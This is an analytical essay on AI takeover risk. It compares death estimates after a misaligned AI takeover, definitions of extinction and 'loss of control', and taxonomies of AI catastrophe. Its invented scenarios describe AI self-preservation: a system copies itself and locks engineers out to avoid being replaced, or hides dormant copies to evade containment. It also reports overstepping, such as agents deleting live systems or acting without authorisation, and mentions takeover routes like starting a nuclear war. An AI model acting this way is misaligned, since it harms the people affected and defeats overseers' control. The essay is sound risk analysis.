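| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion hasn't caused extinction | About 25%, on the same condition |
| All three, as Greenblatt combines them | About 25% | About 50% |

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. He thinks about 35% of people die in the remaining 75% of cases, which contributes about 26% (0.75 × 0.35). Adding the 25% from extinction gives roughly 50%.

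Greenblatt doesn't explain the 35%, but his other numbers give a similar figure. Industrial expansion that doesn't cause extinction contributes about 14 percentage points of expected deaths. Humanity survives the expansion in 85% of cases, so the expansion kills about 16% of people on average in those cases. By a similar calculation, the takeover kills about 21% if humanity survives that too. If the two causes are independent, together they kill 1 − (0.84 × 0.79), or about 34%, and deaths from active malice add a little more.

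The most important number is the 85%. If we ignore trade with aliens and use Greenblatt's later estimate of 35% for AI systems that care about us for their own reasons, we get 0.35 × 0.85, or about 30%. Industrial expansion would then kill a large fraction of people in about 70% of takeovers instead of 25%. A reader who finds trade with aliens far-fetched should therefore be much more worried than Greenblatt about what follows a takeover.

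His own estimates have also changed. In comments on Soares's post, he first gave a takeover a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone, so extinction was about 33% likely. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. After publishing his 2025 estimate, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to perhaps 35%. He also gave perhaps 25% for something effectively like extinction. If the extinction figure also covers only industrial expansion, it replaces the 15%, and the total chance of extinction rises to about a third.

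The deaths from the takeover itself are just as uncertain. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI might not. One suggested that an AI with enough working robots to rebuild afterwards could take power fastest by starting a nuclear war. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear war would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people.

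### Almost everyone or almost nobody

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks deaths on this middling scale are unlikely and expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or almost everyone. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight back desperately, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids protect people well until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly.

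Levin also compares the possible outcomes to those of plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that AI systems that misbehave today often seem confused or deliberately malicious, so we shouldn't expect a hostile superintelligence to calculate how many galaxies it would lose by sparing us.

The plane crash comparison is less convincing than the others because an AI, unlike a crash, might choose how many people to kill. It would have little to fear from survivors if it were powerful enough. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself against humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

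Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those with no takeover, so his 29% is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25%.

Levin says his figures imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He can get this only by assuming that nearly all takeovers fall in the first two groups, which together make up 37% of futures. If everyone dies in the first group and about half die in the second, these futures contribute about 33 percentage points of expected deaths, and 33/37 is about 89%. So his "almost nobody dies" outcome seems to consist almost entirely of futures in which AI never takes over.

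If 10 of the 63 points were AI takeovers that killed almost nobody, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to 33 out of 47, or 70%. The main disagreement between Levin and Greenblatt is therefore whether an AI could take over without killing many people. Levin's 29% also includes both extinction and outcomes where a remnant survives but is permanently powerless, and he doesn't say how much of it is extinction.

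### What past events suggest

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated how often past events resembling the arrival of superhuman AI led to extinction. Forecasters often start from such groups of similar events, called reference classes. For example, about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the other seven has caused any extinctions. The average extinction rate is about 6% across the great apes and about 0.1% across 450 primate species.

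Freitas-Groff combines many classes in different ways and gets mean estimates from 0.03% to 4% for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070. He puts the probability of AI controlling the resources that people now have at 16% to 26%. He considers this gap a distinctive result. It seems to support the view that AI is much more likely to take control than to kill everyone.

However, the first number is a probability, while the second is mostly an expected share of resources. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything or a certainty that it controls a fifth of everything. Neither number is conditional on a takeover, so we can't divide one by the other to find the chance of extinction after a takeover.

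| Reference class, over 50 years | Extinction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species arrives | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier threatening or major inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | – |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |

The arrival of a newly capable species, which Freitas-Groff gives the most weight, is the class most like a takeover, and its average figures for extinction and control are almost the same. The overall gap between the two comes from the other classes, where much of what counts as control has little to do with losing power. The 30.5% for AI systems, for example, is based on how much of the economy AI could automate, and the figures for governments and companies include government spending as a share of the economy. I doubt many people would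 call either a takeover.

Freitas-Groff points out that AI control could be good for humanity, and that existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between his two ranges. His work is a reasonable check on the view that powerful AI can only result in extinction, but it can't settle what happens after a misaligned AI has taken over.

### What counts as everyone dying

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. For Greenblatt, extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He also counts some people as dead whose bodies are still alive, such as those whose minds the AI has altered without their informed consent, so drastically that they are effectively different people. Uploading people counts as death too, unless they agree to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

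Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of extinction, that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, gives different answers for some futures.

| After a takeover | Greenblatt | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it | Extinction | Disempowerment |
| Everyone freely chooses to become an upload | Survival | Arguably extinction |
| The last people die out 400 years later | Not extinction | Extinction |
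| Everyone lives a normal lifespan but nobody has children | Extinction | Extinction, once the last person dies |

Greenblatt's definitions have also changed, so his earlier and later percentages don't measure quite the same thing. When he gave his earlier estimates in the comments on Soares's post, he didn't count it as killing if an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan but didn't let civilisation continue afterwards. By his 2025 definition, that would be extinction.

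Soares uses a broader idea of death. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he wouldn't count replacing us with an improved imitation as sparing us. He also thought it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. His position was considerably weaker than the title of his book suggests, since he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

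Greenblatt doesn't think uploads explain much of the disagreement. He says that counting all uploads without informed consent as death wouldn't make a big difference to his numbers, because keeping people physically alive would take an AI only slightly more resources than uploading them, since it would have to round everybody up first either way.

One commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die would be misleading if that isn't true. Soares replied that he could see no plausible future for humanity that doesn't include something he would clearly call death.

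## Is loss of control a mechanism or an outcome?

Loss of control can be either a mechanism or an outcome, and people who use the phrase often don't say which they mean. When a driver loses control of a car on ice, the car might be back in its lane two seconds later, or it might hit a tree. "Loss of control" could mean the skid, the seconds in which the steering does nothing or, in an accident report, the whole crash. Writers on AI use the phrase just as loosely, and they also disagree about how hard it must be to regain control for the phrase to apply.

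### Five definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task), defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition covers the state of the AI systems and how hard it is to reverse, but not how it came about. The systems might have deceived their operators, or people might have stopped checking. The definition also doesn't cover what happens to humanity, which the report treats as a separate question, with possible outcomes as severe as marginalisation or extinction.

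The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, includes loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Its definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The definition therefore includes both a condition and several processes that could produce it, but it doesn't require the condition to last.

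The two definitions can classify small failures differently. Suppose an operator can't stop a model for ten minutes and then cuts its power. Under the Code's wording, people lost the ability to shut the model down, but under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, they never lost control, because regaining it was easy.

Other definitions also differ on whether loss of control is an outcome or a mechanism. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and covers both people who passively give control away and AI systems that actively undermine it. A US bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025 instead lists behaviours, such as acting against instructions, going beyond the intended scope or subverting a shutdown. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control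 from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a condition in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They then study only one process, power-seeking by AI systems, because they expect it to have the most severe and irreversible consequences.

| Definition | Process | Condition | Must control be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|---|
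| *International AI Safety Report* | Not specified | AI systems are outside anyone's control | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Misalignment, deception and others, as possible sources | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Singapore Consensus | People give control away, or AI systems undermine it | AI systems are outside human control | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | A list of ways to disobey or exceed instructions | None apart from the behaviour | No |
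| Uuk and colleagues | Not specified in the definition | Developers can't reliably predict or steer a system | No |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers often confuse control over AI systems with control over the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. Losing control over AI supposedly leads to losing control over those things, but it isn't always clear how. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who can't cook, for example, would lack control over feeding himself even after a great harvest.

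On this definition, people could lose control while every AI system did what its owner wanted, as in Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment, and that disempowerment could become permanent. They could also keep control even if an AI system had escaped, provided it didn't disrupt anything they needed, and such a system might be little more than a nuisance.

### The Playbook's three bands

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* partly because they couldn't find a definition that officials could act on. Existing definitions differed on whether the AI had to be more intelligent than people or only a "sufficiently capable machine", whether people lost control or oversight, and whether the loss could be reversed. Usage in other industries didn't settle the question, since in nuclear safety "loss of control"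 can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

Stix and colleagues then compared the Code with the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, because wide consultation had shaped both. They found that the Code's wording could cover things AI systems already do, such as when a coding system wiped a database after its user had told it to change nothing. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a very costly recovery would count. The 2026 edition makes clear that an "extremely costly" recovery is enough, but the disagreement with the Code remains.

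So they sorted scenarios instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They rated each on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave them three bands:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. None of the 12 scenarios fell here.
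- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fell here.
- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction. This band has the other four.

The line between the first two bands is about $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. The upper line is existential catastrophe.

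Two invented events show how the bands work. In both, an AI system that manages an organisation's computers detects a plan to replace it, copies itself to other machines and locks the engineers out. In the first, the system belongs to a warehouse company, and the engineers unplug everything within an hour. In the second, the system runs the electricity supply of several countries, and blackouts continue for five weeks while engineers replace thousands of computers.

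| | Warehouse | Electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The AI system copies itself and locks people out | The same |
| Cost | $3 million | $200 billion |
| Score out of 100 on each axis | 44 | 77 |
| Band | Deviation | Bounded loss of control |
| End state | Recovery | Recovery |

The scores follow the Playbook's formula, in which a cost of $1 scores 0, $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds just under 7 points. The $1.4 billion line is at 62.

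The AI system behaved identically in both events, but on the Playbook's account the warehouse never suffered a loss of control. Stix and colleagues list Deviation as one of three "degrees" of loss of control but argue that it shouldn't count as loss of control, because none of the scenarios they plotted is so mild and because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which implies a significant impact on the EU market. That's a reasonable choice for a regulator who has to set priorities. But an engineer who watched the copying begin couldn't tell whether control was being lost, because that would depend on how much damage followed. Stix and colleagues accept that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

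Persistence also differs somewhat from recoverability. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, without standing the fallen ones back up. If an AI system erases the only copy of an archive and somebody stops it a minute later, persistence is low but the archive is permanently lost. Recovery itself is a criterion only for the Strict band.

The cost estimates cause a further problem because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, as the scenarios rarely included much detail on persistence. Every scenario therefore has equal scores on both axes, and the graph can't distinguish a terrible but brief event from a mild one that never ends. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy. It works worst for disempowerment, which they left out as too uncertain. If people were rich and comfortable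 but had permanently lost their influence, the economic damage might be close to zero. By cost alone, this would be a Deviation, although Stix and colleagues describe their upper line as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future.

Their scenario groups have a similar difficulty. They grouped the 12 scenarios by outcome because most involved several mechanisms that they couldn't consistently separate. But the list of outcomes includes two engineered pandemics and a war, which are mechanisms, alongside the four extinctions. In a footnote, they concede that it might be better to record what happened immediately before each extinction.

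### Sorting by how people lose control

Other researchers classify loss of control by how it happens. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for decisions or other important functions until they can no longer intervene effectively. Analysts can often apply these labels while events are still unfolding, but the labels don't indicate severity or the end state.

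The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control broadly enough to include both active and passive kinds, but its section on the subject covers only the active kind. It gives three conditions for such scenarios: AI systems must be able to undermine control, be inclined to do so, and operate somewhere that gives them the opportunity. Passive loss of control requires neither of the first two. An AI system could be obedient and unable to deceive anyone, and people could still forget how to manage without it. Evidence that AI systems can't yet evade oversight therefore doesn't show that passive loss of control is unlikely.

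Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, combines process with recoverability, but keeps them on separate levels. The starting point is whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly incidents by process:

- **Adversarial** loss of control means that an AI system intentionally tries to undermine human control.
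- **Accidental** loss of control comes from the way systems and societies fit together. People might depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills, or many AI systems might interact too fast for anyone to intervene.

The division matters because the two kinds need different responses. An adversary adapts, so authorities would have to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. In an accident, breaking the connections between systems may be enough. Automatic cut-outs can do this, just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly.

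Both invented events above are active and adversarial. The two pairs of labels usually agree, but not always. If trading programs trigger each other's trades and crash a market within seconds, the loss of control is accidental. It isn't clearly active, because no program is acting to escape oversight, and it isn't a gradual surrender of decisions.

Gruetzemacher treats severity separately, in three classes based on how drastic a response the incident justifies. The mildest allows measures up to isolating a single data centre, and the most extreme involves emergency shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure. This is cleaner than the Playbook's arrangement, because the same process can appear in any class. It isn't perfectly consistent, though, because the mildest class includes incidents that developers can "trivially" stop, whereas the definition requires control to be extremely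 costly to regain. Those incidents might fit better under a separate label, "sub-LOC", which covers cases where there is a straightforward way back to full control.

Gruetzemacher also notes that when recovery is impossible, the result isn't always extinction. Humanity could instead be locked indefinitely into a dystopia or complete marginalisation. Whether recovery is possible also depends on what people have done beforehand, not only on the AI system. If power stations had physical off-switches that only people could operate, an otherwise irrecoverable incident might become extremely damaging but recoverable, even if the AI system behaved the same way.

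### A hazard or a harm?

The December 2025 review by Barrett and colleagues describes two ways to classify loss of control. In the more common view, it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. If nobody controls the system that supplies oxygen to a hospital, the patients are in danger but have not yet been hurt. In the other view, which the review attributes to Francesca Gomez, loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside financial loss and loss of life. The review describes it as a psychological harm that people need to prevent whatever else follows.

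Barrett and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that begins by identifying losses, which are the real-world outcomes to avoid, and hazards, which are system states that could lead to them. On the common view, loss of control is a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which also uses hazardous states and losses, instead treats it as a loss. It lists "loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase" among six losses that the managers of an AI company would find unacceptable, along with lost revenue and a damaged reputation. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this makes loss of control part of the damage rather than the scenario. Either choice is workable, but an analyst who treated loss of control as both would have to be careful not to count it twice.

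The argument that loss of control is a harm because it causes distress is fairly weak. A company might lose control of a system overnight, regain it by chance and never find out, so nobody would be distressed. A better argument, already made about disempowerment, is that self-government may matter for its own sake. This supports Gomez's view when control over humanity's future is at stake, but supports it much less when a company loses control of its software for an afternoon.

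A scale can also hide the choice between hazard and harm. The highest warning level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* combines compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale. A complete loss of control that hadn't yet hurt anyone wouldn't meet that description, even though a warning would be most useful then.

### Control lost and regained

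Whether loss of control has already happened depends on which meaning a writer uses. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of real-world incidents. It also says that its detection framework couldn't be tested on real incidents "because none have been confirmed". These statements are compatible because the Observatory's incidents are cases of scheming, deception and other behaviour that might precede loss of control, whereas nobody had confirmed that an AI system had escaped human control.

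One example from Bollinger and colleagues is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) at the cloud computing company AWS. In December 2025, the agent had a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system that customers were using, which took the service down for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues stress that the agent was working as designed. Nobody had to fight the agent to restore the service, so the end state was recovery.

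The incidents of July 2026 were a clearer case of the process. AI agents acted on outside systems without authorisation, and people then contained them. Under the Code's wording, this was loss of control, since for a time nobody was reliably directing the agents. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording, whether it was loss of control depends on whether regaining control was extremely costly. Under the Playbook's method, the classification depends on the total damage. The incidents did not leave humanity as a whole in any of the permanent end states.

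In Sienicki and Sienicki's chain from hazard to permanent loss, the July incidents stopped at the first barrier, intervention. They are good evidence that AI agents can act outside their authority in the real world, but much weaker evidence about whether people could contain a more capable system that was determined to survive. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system might hide dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart them after the emergency measures ended, so people could mistake containment for recovery.

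## Which classifications of AI catastrophe mix mechanisms with end states?

Several widely used classifications mix mechanisms with end states, including the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice and the seven domains of a large AI risk database compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Others are based on cause alone, and a few record cause and result separately. When it isn't obvious which kind a list is, a rule from traditional logic helps.

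### The rule of division

Logicians used to teach "division", which means splitting a class into smaller classes. Stock's textbook *Deductive Logic* (Oxford, 1888) gives two rules for it. A division must have a single basis, meaning one respect in which the members differ, such as colour or location, and the smaller classes must together cover the whole class. Stock adds that if a division has a single basis, its classes can't overlap.

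Frické's *Logical division* (2016) gives an example of a division that breaks the single-basis rule. The London Education Classification, a scheme for organising material about education, divided learners into teenagers, adults, older people, parents and housewives. These classes are based on age, family and occupation at once, so a 40-year-old mother who keeps house belongs in three of the five.

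Stock thinks there is no better test of a division than to look for overlaps, and that any overlap shows that the division mixes two bases. The second claim is slightly too strong. Frické mentions magazines divided into scientific, literary and mathematical. These classes overlap because mathematical magazines are also scientific, but all three are based on subject. Classes of causes can overlap because an event can have more than one cause. A house fire caused by both a dropped match and broken sprinklers belongs in two classes of a sensible list of causes.

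Stock points out that a list can also mix bases without any overlap. Triangles can be divided into scalene (no equal sides), isosceles (exactly two equal sides) and equiangular (three equal angles). The first two classes are defined by sides and the third by angles, but no triangle falls into more than one, because a triangle with three equal angles always has three equal sides. Similarly, somebody who is certain that every AI takeover kills everyone could treat "takeover" and "extinction" as the same entry, and the mistake would show up only if a takeover left people alive.

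Stock also says that the basis has to change when we subdivide a class. A list can have AI takeover as one entry and then split it into takeovers that kill everybody and takeovers that don't. The problem is listing "AI takeover" and "extinction" at the same level.

These points give a short test for any list of AI catastrophes:

1. Take the entries at one level and ask which question each of them answers. "What set it off?", "What did the damage?" and "What state is humanity left in?" are different questions.
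2. Invent an event that fits two entries. If the entries answer different questions, the list is mixed. If they answer the same question, the event may simply have two causes.
3. Invent an event that fits none of them.

A list of AI catastrophes might have three entries: a misaligned AI that seeks power, a pathogen that AI helped to design, and an AI-enabled dystopia. An AI system that seizes power and keeps people alive in misery fits both the first and third entries. The list is mixed because the power-seeking AI is a cause and the dystopia is an end state. Replacing "dystopia" with a route to one, such as a regime that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, would fix this. The list would still fail the third step, because it has no place for people who slowly hand over their decisions to obedient AI systems.

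### Lists that mix the two

**Chin's six risks.** The catastrophic risks in Chin's paper are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Weapons and cyberattacks are ways of doing damage, "environmental" describes what gets damaged, and loss of control is a condition people might end up in. Chin chose CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because AI companies typically test their models for such dangers. Chin added the other three because they are increasingly seen as credible and have different characteristics.

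In Chin's own example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct. By the entries' names alone, this is also a CBRN catastrophe.

Chin avoids most of this confusion by describing each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether one AI system or many are involved. These dimensions limit the CBRN entry to people who misuse AI, so it excludes a bioweapon that an AI system makes for its own purposes. But none of the dimensions covers whether humanity survives or recovers.

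Chin suggests that AI-enabled surveillance, which could lead to authoritarian rule and the eventual loss of autonomy, has a similar profile to CBRN weapons. The two are similar in cause, since both involve people deliberately misusing a capable system. If we classify by end state, however, surveillance belongs with gradual loss of control, which Chin also expects to end in people losing their autonomy.

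The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice lists four systemic risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Three of these are processes, described as risks from "enabling" something such as a large cyberattack, but loss of control is a condition.

The mixture is milder than in the dystopia example, because loss of control over a single model is not an end state for humanity. But the entries still overlap. A model that deceived senior officials so that they wouldn't switch it off, and then attacked a power grid, would fall under loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence.

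The same appendix already separates most of what a cleaner list would need. One part divides risks by what they threaten: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Another lists characteristics of risks, including whether their effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. A third lists possible sources of risk, such as a model's ability to evade oversight or its tendency to seek power. The four specified risks draw on all three parts but leave out reversibility.

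Gaps matter less here, because the four aren't meant to cover everything. Companies also have to compile their own list of risks from the five types of threat, and the examples they must consider include concentration of power.

**The domains of the MIT repository.** For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks from existing classifications, and their database now holds 1,612 risks from 65 of them. Some of these classifications sorted risks by broad causes, such as when or why a risk arises, and others by particular hazards or harms. A category like "Diffusion of responsibility" had no counterpart among categories like "Noisy Training Data", so they abandoned a single scheme and built two.

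The AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains, mixes mechanisms with end states throughout. For example, its domain for socioeconomic and environmental harms includes both competition between AI developers, which is a cause, and increased inequality, which is a result. A single catastrophe can therefore fit several subdomains. If companies race each other, one of them releases a misaligned system, and people hand over so many decisions to it that they no longer have a say, the catastrophe fits three: "competitive dynamics", "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "loss of human agency and autonomy".

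Slattery and his co-authors recorded each risk as its original authors had presented it, without interpreting it, so their database mixes mechanisms and end states as the literature does. This is reasonable for a database that people will search by topic, but the share of risks in each category doesn't measure danger. "AI pursuing its own goals" accounts for 7% of the risks in the database and "loss of human agency and autonomy" for 3%, which shows only how often the listed risks fell under each heading. In some futures, AI pursuing its own goals would cause the loss of human agency and autonomy.

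### Lists that go by cause alone

**The causal taxonomy of the MIT repository.** Slattery and colleagues' other scheme classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each risk gets one value for each of these three factors, and none of them describes the result itself.

Every question also has an "Other" option for risks that are ambiguous or incompletely described. Frické recommends this kind of catch-all class, at least as a way to make sure that nothing is left out. About 20% of risks went into "Other" for who or what causes them, 31% for intent and 25% for timing. The taxonomy is exhaustive partly because "Other" includes the risks that can't be classified more specifically.

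*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Extinction and a permanent dystopian society aren't on the list because the paper treats them as outcomes that the risks might lead to.

The list has a single basis, but its entries overlap because one event, like the house fire, can have two causes. Somebody who deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent is a malicious user, and the agent is a rogue AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors include this case under malicious use. Similarly, a company losing a race might cut back on safety and then have an accident.

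Some of the smaller headings, such as mass unemployment, dependence on AI systems and the displacement of humanity under the AI race, look more like results than causes. But a race might lead to these, and Stock's rule allows a change of basis at a lower level.

**Who is accountable.** Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, set out to cover every societal-scale harm from AI. They do this with a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who create the technology:

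| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating it? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | "Bigger than expected" |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | "Worse than expected" |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Are they primarily acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

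If all five answers are yes, the harm counts as state weaponisation. Engineers use the same idea in fault trees, which trace a failure back through its possible causes. Every harm falls into some category, since each question must be answered yes or no. Stock makes the same point about any division into a class and its opposite, such as white and not-white.

All five questions are about the creators, and each applies only to the cases left over from the earlier ones, so the list is an ordinary subdivision and does not have five separate bases.

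Critch and Russell ignore the end state when they assign categories. They put the "flash crash" of 2010 under diffusion of responsibility. Trading programs from many companies wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and people then reversed the damage. The same category includes a story about fully automated companies that trade mostly with each other and gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The story has two endings. In the better one, people manage to shut the companies down but suffer decades of hardship and possibly famine. In the worse one, there is a war or humanity dies out.

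The classification doesn't follow the mechanism closely either. Suppose a misaligned AI system made by a single company takes over the world. If the company expected no substantial risk, the takeover is "worse than expected". If it knew the risk and carried on because the product was profitable, the same takeover is "willful indifference". So the categories describe the initiating failure, much as Critch and Tsimerman's later five categories are based on who intended to kill.

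An exhaustive list with a single basis can still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which leaves no overlaps or gaps. They classify by accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies catastrophes as "decisive" or "accumulative" according to their causal pathway. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event, which could be fairly modest, causes a collapse that people can't recover from.

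The decisive and accumulative types both end in a permanent loss, so they differ mainly by mechanism. But the definitions allow the decisive type to end in extinction or any unrecoverable decline, and the accumulative type only in collapse. Kulveit's gradual disempowerment doesn't fit either definition very well, because people could slowly lose their influence with no abrupt event, no trigger and no collapse.

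There are also borderline cases. Suppose an AI system seizes power overnight in a society that has spent twenty years handing its armies and power stations over to machines. The seizure was sudden, but it might have failed without the earlier handover. A fair test is to count the catastrophe as decisive if the final event would also have ruined a healthy society.

Kasirzadeh wrote the paper partly in response to a much more common division, between existential risks and social risks such as disinformation, discrimination and surveillance. People usually separate these by how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can recover from it. The division is fine for classifying results, but people often treat existential and social risks as separate subjects, with different causes and different experts. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, said his worries differed from those of Timnit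 Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, because hers weren't "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms Gebru worries about could be early stages of a catastrophe that Hinton would consider existential.

Even a definition of catastrophe can mix mechanism with end state. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. On a strict reading of this definition, if humanity became permanently powerless through many small steps, no existential catastrophe would have happened.

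### Keeping two bases side by side

A classification can cover both cause and result by sorting on each separately. Frické describes a jeweller who sorts rings by price and, separately, by gemstone, so each ring has a place in both schemes and "expensive diamond ring" combines the two. Librarians call this faceted classification. It is usually better than a single list, which would present "expensive" and "diamond" as alternatives.

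**Cause and severity.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), classifies AI risks by their cause and, separately, by how bad they could get. The causes are misuse, misalignment and systemic effects that emerge when AI becomes part of economies and governments. The levels of severity are individual or local, catastrophic and existential. Another version of the chapter, CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, explains that causes and levels of severity can combine in many ways, such as an existential risk caused by systemic failures.

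This is one of the clearest schemes, but it still lists some results as causes. Its systemic risks include "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and "value lock-in", which freezes today's moral and political views. Grey and Segerie describe value lock-in as irreversible. If that is part of the term's meaning, naming it as the cause already implies that recovery is impossible, and the severity scale adds little.

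The severity scale also uses two criteria. Catastrophic risks affect about 10% of the world's population and allow for eventual recovery, while existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. The line between local and catastrophic therefore depends on the number of people affected, and the line between catastrophic and existential depends on recoverability. Permanent disempowerment with no deaths thus ranks, sensibly, above a pandemic that kills a billion people before society rebuilds. The scale also has a gap, because Grey and Segerie's local risks affect at most hundreds of thousands of people, while 10% of the world is about 800 million. A disaster that affected 50 million people would fall between the two, although they also say that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions", which would include it.

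CeSIA's other version of the chapter defines existential risk more narrowly, as events that could eliminate humanity or kill large numbers of people and leave the survivors without the means to rebuild. That excludes a future in which people are comfortable but powerless. But the same page gives a permanent dystopia under a global totalitarian regime as an example of an existential risk.

The second half of Chin's analysis separates mechanisms from results much better than the list of six risks does. Chin breaks each of the six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence, as with CBRN weapons. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI systems with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is loss of human autonomy. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is an unstable world, almost any event could be the trigger, and the consequence is war.

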